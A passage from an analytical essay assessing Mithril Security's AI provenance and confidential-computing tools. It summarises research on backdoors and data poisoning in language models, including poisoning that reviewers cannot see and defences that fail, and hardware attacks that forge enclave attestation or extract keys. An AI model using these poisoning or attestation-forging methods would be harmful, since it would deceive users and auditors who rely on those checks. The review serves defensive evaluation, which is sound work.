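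The Future of Life Institute supported AICert with regulators in mind. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) note that the EU's AI Act requires developers to document how they trained a model, including the computing power they used, and that regulators have to trust what developers report. AICert's record includes a figure for computing power, taken from the training software.

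### Whether AICert can rule out a backdoor

A backdoor in a model is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Huynh wrote in his account of Mithril's history that AICert "could also prove models were not backdoored", and that Mithril had tested this by backdooring some models itself. But Millet wrote in the company's summer 2024 update that AICert does not audit the training code or data for backdoors. Aguirre and Millet wrote that a verifier could attest that fine-tuning had introduced no backdoors, but later in the same article they said the project had "yet to address the detection of poisoned models and datasets".

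Millet's statement in the update follows from how AICert works, but Huynh's doesn't. AICert proves that certain weights came from a certain base model, program and data set. If all three inputs are clean, the weights should be clean too, but AICert provides no evidence that the inputs are clean. It can detect edits made to the weights after training. PoisonGPT was made with such an edit, and if Mithril's test models were too, AICert would have detected them.

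| Problem | Does the publisher's signature reveal it? | Does AICert's record reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger uploads an altered copy under a similar name | Yes, if the user checks who signed | Yes, if the user compares the hash of the weights |
| The developer edits the weights after training | No | Yes |
| The developer trains on data other than the data it names | No | Yes |
| The named data contains poisoned examples | No | No, but it identifies the data |
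| The base model already has a backdoor | No | No, but it identifies the base model |

### Whether reviewing the data is enough

Much in the table depends on the people who review the data, and a few hundred bad documents can be enough to create a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model saw over twenty times as much clean data as the smallest.

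For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were roughly 155 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing even one that was poisoned.

Software could easily search for gibberish, so this attack would be easier to find than the percentage suggests. AICert also covers only fine-tuning data, which is much smaller. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, but a person could read all 2,000 of Alice's examples in a few days.

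Reading them might not help, though. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned data in a way that reviewers can't see. They told a model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable fondness for it. One remaining answer explains an API as "A software intermediary." Other models trained on these answers still came to favour the target. In tests on three additional models, the attack's success rate ranged from 6% to 96%, depending on the model and the target, compared with zero after training on clean data.

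None of the 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues applied to the data reliably stopped the attack. In one, they told another model exactly how the attack worked and had it filter the examples. In another, a model reworded every answer. But the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, and the main experiments used data sets that were entirely poisoned. An attacker would probably have to supply most of the data set, whereas the gibberish attack needs only a few hundred documents.

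These results seriously weaken the idea that public review plus AICert would make a model trustworthy, but provenance would still be useful. If someone later discovers that a data set was poisoned, signed records would identify the models trained on it, much as batch numbers let a food company recall contaminated meat. Huynh and Hardouin say that without constant review their tools provide accountability only after the fact. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on the data and tests of the finished model. Those tests sometimes detected their attack, though less often when it needed a trigger.

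### AICert's status and a newer alternative

AICert never became a finished product. Huynh wrote that Mithril decided not to launch it for lack of demand. In *AICert v1.0*, Millet announced a new version in 2024 but still described it as a proof of concept, and no outside party had audited it at that point. A May 2025 index of its code repository shows no changes since June 2024. In August 2025, RAND warned against using AICert in production. The warning closely follows one in Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!*, so RAND was probably repeating Mithril's advice rather than reporting the result of a test.

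Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos write in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) that developers' claims about training are still rarely bound cryptographically to the models they describe.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, offer a newer design, AFTune, for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. The provider trains on its normal machines, saving intermediate results and sending the customer their hashes so that it can't change them later. The customer then picks parts of the run to check, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. An enclave on the provider's side recomputes each part and reports whether the results match the saved ones. The weights stay secret, and the enclave never has to hold the whole model.

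Unlike AICert, AFTune checks the computation itself, but only in the parts the customer picks, so it can miss a small change elsewhere. It also accepts results that are close but not identical, to allow for rounding. Xia and colleagues insist on exact replay because a cheating provider could exploit this kind of tolerance by making many small changes that add up. Jin and colleagues also assume nobody can break into the enclave.

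## The objection that the hardware cannot be trusted

The most serious objection to Huynh's approach is that researchers have broken into enclaves many times. An enclave moves the user's trust from the AI provider to the chip's manufacturer. Kisand and Randmets (2025), in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, write that anyone who relies on Intel's enclaves has to assume that the hardware has no back doors and that Intel is honest. Outsiders can't confirm either, because they know almost nothing about how Intel's processors work internally. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that whoever holds a manufacturer's signing keys could in principle produce a valid report for any software, even without the chip.

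A hospital may still prefer to trust Intel over an unfamiliar start-up, because Intel has a large business to lose and little interest in the hospital's recordings, but even an honest manufacturer can make a faulty chip.

### Why the operator is well placed to spy

A side-channel attack infers secrets from by-products of a computation, such as its timing or memory use, without reading the data directly. A remote attacker sees little of this, but the machine's operator controls the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), and can therefore interrupt the protected program, run other programs on the same processor, and watch the same computation many times.

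SGX encrypts the contents of memory but doesn't hide which locations a program uses. Suppose a program in an enclave looks up each word of a medical note in a table, with "benign" at location 40 and "malignant" at location 90. An operator who sees the program read location 90 learns the diagnosis without decrypting anything. Real measurements are noisier, but they reveal information in the same way.

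Programmers can prevent this leak by making the program use the same memory locations in the same order whatever the data is. AMD recommends this kind of defence in *TDXRay*, its response to researchers who traced the memory use of Intel TDX virtual machines from the host. AMD regards such tracing as a known technique that SEV-SNP does not promise to prevent. Kisand and Randmets warn that the defence is often difficult to apply to programs that process data, and can slow them down significantly.

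### Why a stolen attestation key is so damaging

In *CacheOut* (2020), van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues presented an attack that leaked data from Intel processors, including from inside enclaves. They extended it into SGAxe, which extracted the private keys that sign SGX attestation reports. They took the keys from a fully updated machine that Intel considered trustworthy, and Intel's attestation service accepted the reports they forged. To demonstrate this, they set up a Twitter bot that would sign a report for anyone who asked.

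A stolen attestation key can do more damage than the theft of a single recording from an enclave. Suppose the start-up that transcribes the hospital's voice notes has such a key. It could run its server on an ordinary machine and sign a report containing the published hash, the hospital's challenge and an encryption key that the start-up itself holds. The report would pass every check, and the start-up could read every recording from then on. The hospital might even be worse off than if it had no attestation, because it might not have sent the recordings without that proof.

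The key isn't tied to one program, so a thief could impersonate other services whose clients accept reports from that chip. In some modes, SGX hides which chip signed a report, which makes a forger hard to trace. Van Schaik and colleagues knew of no malicious use of SGAxe.

### How long the fixes take

Intel repairs flaws like this by updating the processor's microcode, its lowest layer of software. These updates usually reach users through the makers of their computers. The SGX.Fail study, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, looked at six well-known SGX flaws and found that computer makers took almost two months after publication to release a fix. Some products had a fix before publication, while others got one several months later or not at all.

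The researchers then examined two real deployments. One was Secret Network, a blockchain with private transactions, where every participating enclave held a copy of the same master key. The ÆPIC Leak flaw became public on 9 August 2022, but Secret Network kept accepting vulnerable machines until 4 October, when it froze registrations after the researchers intervened. By then they had bought a vulnerable machine, joined the network and extracted the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began.

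PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, used SGX to hide disc decryption keys from the people who owned the discs. Its maker, CyberLink, let the program run on outdated machines because it couldn't expect viewers to keep updating their firmware. The researchers took attestation keys from one such machine and used them to obtain the disc keys. In both cases the vendor could have refused unpatched machines, but that would have shut out legitimate users.

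### Attacks with a cheap circuit board

Memory encryption is also meant to protect data from someone who taps the connection between the processor and the memory chips. But current server processors encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same location always produces the same encrypted value. An eavesdropper who can't decrypt a value can still recognise it when it reappears, and can gradually work out what some values represent.

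In 2025, two groups of researchers attacked the connection between the processor and the memory with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the two. KU Leuven reported that its researchers and colleagues at Birmingham had built theirs for less than 50 euros. Their attack, Battering RAM, broke both SGX and AMD's SEV. The other group's attack, WireTap, extracted SGX attestation keys, which its discoverers said in The Hacker News (2025) would let any hacker pose as genuine SGX hardware.

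Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended their WireTap method to DDR5, the type in current servers. They spent less than $1,000 on equipment that an earlier estimate had put at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check with a report from a GPU in a different computer, and ran a language-model application with no protection. For Huynh's purposes, this is the most troubling of the 2025 results, because large language models need GPUs.

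A TEE.fail attacker has to reach the hardware and also compromise the operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack then takes three minutes. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. The manufacturers designed these chips for guarded data centres, so their responses are consistent. But companies such as Mithril offer enclaves as protection from the machine's operator, who can often open the case.

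In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues described another attack in *DDRop*, which works because the processor cannot check that encrypted memory is current. Their interposer, which costs $159 in parts, drops an update to memory, so the processor keeps using old data that still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, they used this to make a virtual machine with a back door pass attestation as a trusted one. An attacker needs only one short visit to install the interposer and can do the rest from software. The researchers suggest that a technician, someone who handles the server in transit, or a law enforcement agency that compels access could install it.

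### Attacks from software alone

Several attacks published in 2026 need no physical access, so the manufacturers can't answer the objection by distinguishing physical attacks from software ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked gives a malicious cloud host full access to a SEV-SNP virtual machine and succeeds every time. CISPA, a German research centre, announced StackWarp, which affects five generations of AMD processors.

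The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers two more attacks, from November. Mior interferes with SEV-SNP while it starts up, and it worked in all 1,000 attempts. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the machine's start-up firmware, but AMD designed SEV-SNP on the assumption that both could be hostile. AMD dates its firmware fix for Mior to 12 August, but planned to give server makers the platform update only in December, after the attack was public.

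| Attack | Published | Protection it breaks | Physical access? | What the researchers obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGAxe | 2020 | SGX | No | Attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | SGX, SEV | Yes | Protected data |
| WireTap | 2025 | SGX | Yes | Attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Yes | Attestation keys on Intel; a program's signing keys on AMD |
| StackWarp | 2026 | SEV-SNP | No | Interference with running programs |
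| Fabricked | April 2026 | SEV-SNP | No | Full access to memory; forged reports |
| BadFuse | May 2026 | SEV-SNP on one generation of chips | No | The secret behind the attestation keys |
| DDRop | September 2026 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Yes | Forged reports on TDX |
| Mior | November 2026 | SEV-SNP | No | Full access to memory; forged reports |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | SEV-SNP | No | A disk-encryption key and other data |

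BadFuse is the hardest of these to recover from. AMD had planned for the possibility that someone would steal an attestation key from old firmware. Each chip contains a secret seed, which serves as the value for version 255, and the chip derives the values for lower versions by hashing:

value for version v − 1 = hash(value for version v)

The signing key for each firmware version comes from that version's value. An attacker who breaks into version 9 can calculate the values for version 8 and below, but can't reverse the hash to get the value for version 10. A client that requires version 10 should therefore be safe.

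Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. With the seed, an attacker can sign reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet. Requiring the latest firmware therefore no longer protects the client, whose only safe option is to reject the chip.

### Mithril's reply

Huynh's colleague Corentin Lauverjat gives Mithril's fullest answer in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw*. In August 2024 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted two root keys, including one that underlies SGX attestation, from an Intel processor. Lauverjat replies that the keys were encrypted with another key that Ermolov didn't have, and that the affected processors were no longer on sale. He complains that news stories often exaggerate SGX flaws, and argues that users can remain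 confident because Intel can revoke any processor it finds to be compromised.

Lauverjat is right about this case, because Ermolov and Intel both agreed that the keys were encrypted. He also acknowledges that the discovery left the affected chips entirely dependent on the remaining key, since Intel burns the root keys into the chip during manufacture and can never replace them. Many chips share that remaining key.

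His general argument about revocation is much weaker. Intel can revoke a processor only after someone discovers the problem, and SGAxe left no trace in ordinary log files. A flaw can also stay open long after Intel learns of it. Researchers told Intel about ÆPIC Leak on 5 December 2021, but Intel's attestation service was not due to start rejecting unpatched machines until 29 November 2022. A vulnerable machine could therefore look trustworthy for 359 days, and the flaw was public for the last 112 of them.

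Revocation also can't make leaked data secret again. If an operator copied a hospital's recordings in March, revoking the chip in November protects only later recordings. If an attacker used TEE.fail to steal a key, Intel could revoke it after learning of the theft, but the attacker could steal another from a different machine. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption in current processors with a microcode update.

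*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, makes a better defence of secure hardware. It argues that manufacturers know how to build stronger enclaves, but too few customers have been willing to accept higher prices or slower speeds to get them. SGX, for example, lost its protection against the replay of old data because that protection slowed the processor down. This is a good reason to expect better chips, but it doesn't help people who have to use the current ones.

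An administrator of an ordinary server can read its data without special skill, so even an enclave open to these attacks makes spying harder, riskier and more expensive. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* similarly recommends that developers keep using SGX as one layer of defence but not the only one.

### What Quarkslab audited

Mithril sometimes answers doubts about security by pointing to the audit of BlindAI. In that audit, Goudarzi and colleagues found one vulnerability, which they rated low, and seven weaknesses, which they classed as informational. The vulnerability allowed someone to exhaust the server's memory by uploading several models. One of the weaknesses was that the software used the fixed value 0 when requesting an attestation report, where good practice is to use a fresh number each time.

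So Millet's later summary that the audit found no vulnerabilities is slightly wrong, but it is broadly fair because the auditors found nothing critical or exploitable.

The audit covered only the server, which is a more important limit. The client decides whether to send the data, so a faulty client could make even a perfect server useless. Goudarzi and colleagues advised Mithril to strengthen the client because it could "easily become an entrypoint for malicious actors". They also studied known attacks on SGX to decide what to test, but an audit of Mithril's code couldn't establish that Intel's chips were sound. BlindAI is no longer maintained in any case, and Intel plans to drop SGX in favour of TDX after a coming generation of server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

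### Whom the user has to trust under each design

Mithril avoided the flaws in Intel's SGX enclaves by moving to vTPMs, but it gave up the enclaves' main protection. According to Mithril Security's *Trust model*, BlindLlama users no longer have to trust the AI provider, but they must still trust the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturers.

In *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI*, Millet writes that someone who controls the hypervisor could copy the memory of the vTPM version, and he recommends that version when the user trusts the cloud provider. For untrusted infrastructure, he recommends Nvidia's H100 GPU with a confidential virtual machine. Even then, he says, most cloud providers support only some of the attestation features, so a user may have to rely on the provider's own attestation service and therefore on the provider.

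| Party | SGX enclave (BlindAI) | vTPM (BlindLlama) | H100 with a confidential virtual machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI provider | No, if it can't physically reach the machine | No | No, if it can't physically reach the machine |
| Cloud provider | To guard the hardware | Completely | To guard the hardware, and on some clouds for attestation |
| Chip manufacturers | Intel | The makers of the cloud's hardware | Nvidia, and either AMD or Intel |
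| Reviewers of the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Huynh's description of BlindLlama is harder to defend than Millet's. In *Introducing BlindLlama, Zero-Trust AI APIs With Privacy Guarantees & Traceability*, Huynh writes that it gives users "end-to-end data protection and proves that it is implemented". People normally take "end-to-end" to mean that nobody between the two ends can read the data, but here the cloud provider can. "Zero-trust" is misleading for the same reason. Huynh says that the product was at an early stage and that the cloud provider vouches for the TPM, but he doesn't tell readers that the provider could copy their prompts from memory. He also doesn't discuss side channels, though a cloud provider that can read memory directly doesn't need them.

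Huynh also relied on "attested TLS", which ties the attestation report to the secure connection, to keep out impostor servers. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research on this technique led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. SC Media doesn't mention BlindLlama, but BlindLlama uses the same technique, which makes Huynh's assurance doubtful.

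BlindLlama could still be useful. A hospital that already keeps its records with Microsoft loses little by trusting Azure with its prompts, and gains protection from a small AI company it knows much less about. The physical attacks have also reduced the advantage of SGX and confidential virtual machines over BlindLlama, since their users now have to trust the cloud provider to guard its servers too.

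### Weights on the customer's own machine

AIGovTool is much more exposed to these attacks than Mithril's other products, because its enclave had to keep out the customer, who had the machine. Unlike a rogue technician in a data centre, who has to avoid cameras and colleagues, a customer can take the server apart in private and try as often as it likes.

A customer with a stolen attestation key could convince the model's owner that an ordinary machine was a genuine enclave, and the owner would then release the weights to it. The customer could then run its copy without the query quota or the off-switch. PowerDVD also kept a publisher's secrets inside an enclave on a customer's computer, and researchers extracted them. Attackers would have reason to put far more effort into getting the weights of a valuable model than the keys to a film.

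AIGovTool's connection with AI governance makes this problem worse. Gloria Z considers using enclaves to check that countries comply with an AI treaty. The inspected party would have the chips, and might be a government with an intelligence service and influence over a manufacturer. She calls key extraction through the memory connection "relatively low-hanging fruit" in that situation.

Older SGX processors had better protection against physical attacks, but according to Chuang and colleagues they supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 14 GB, about 27 times as much. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in secure places. A model's owner could do this by keeping the machine in a data centre that the owner and the customer both trust, but the customer would then no longer run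 the model on its own premises.
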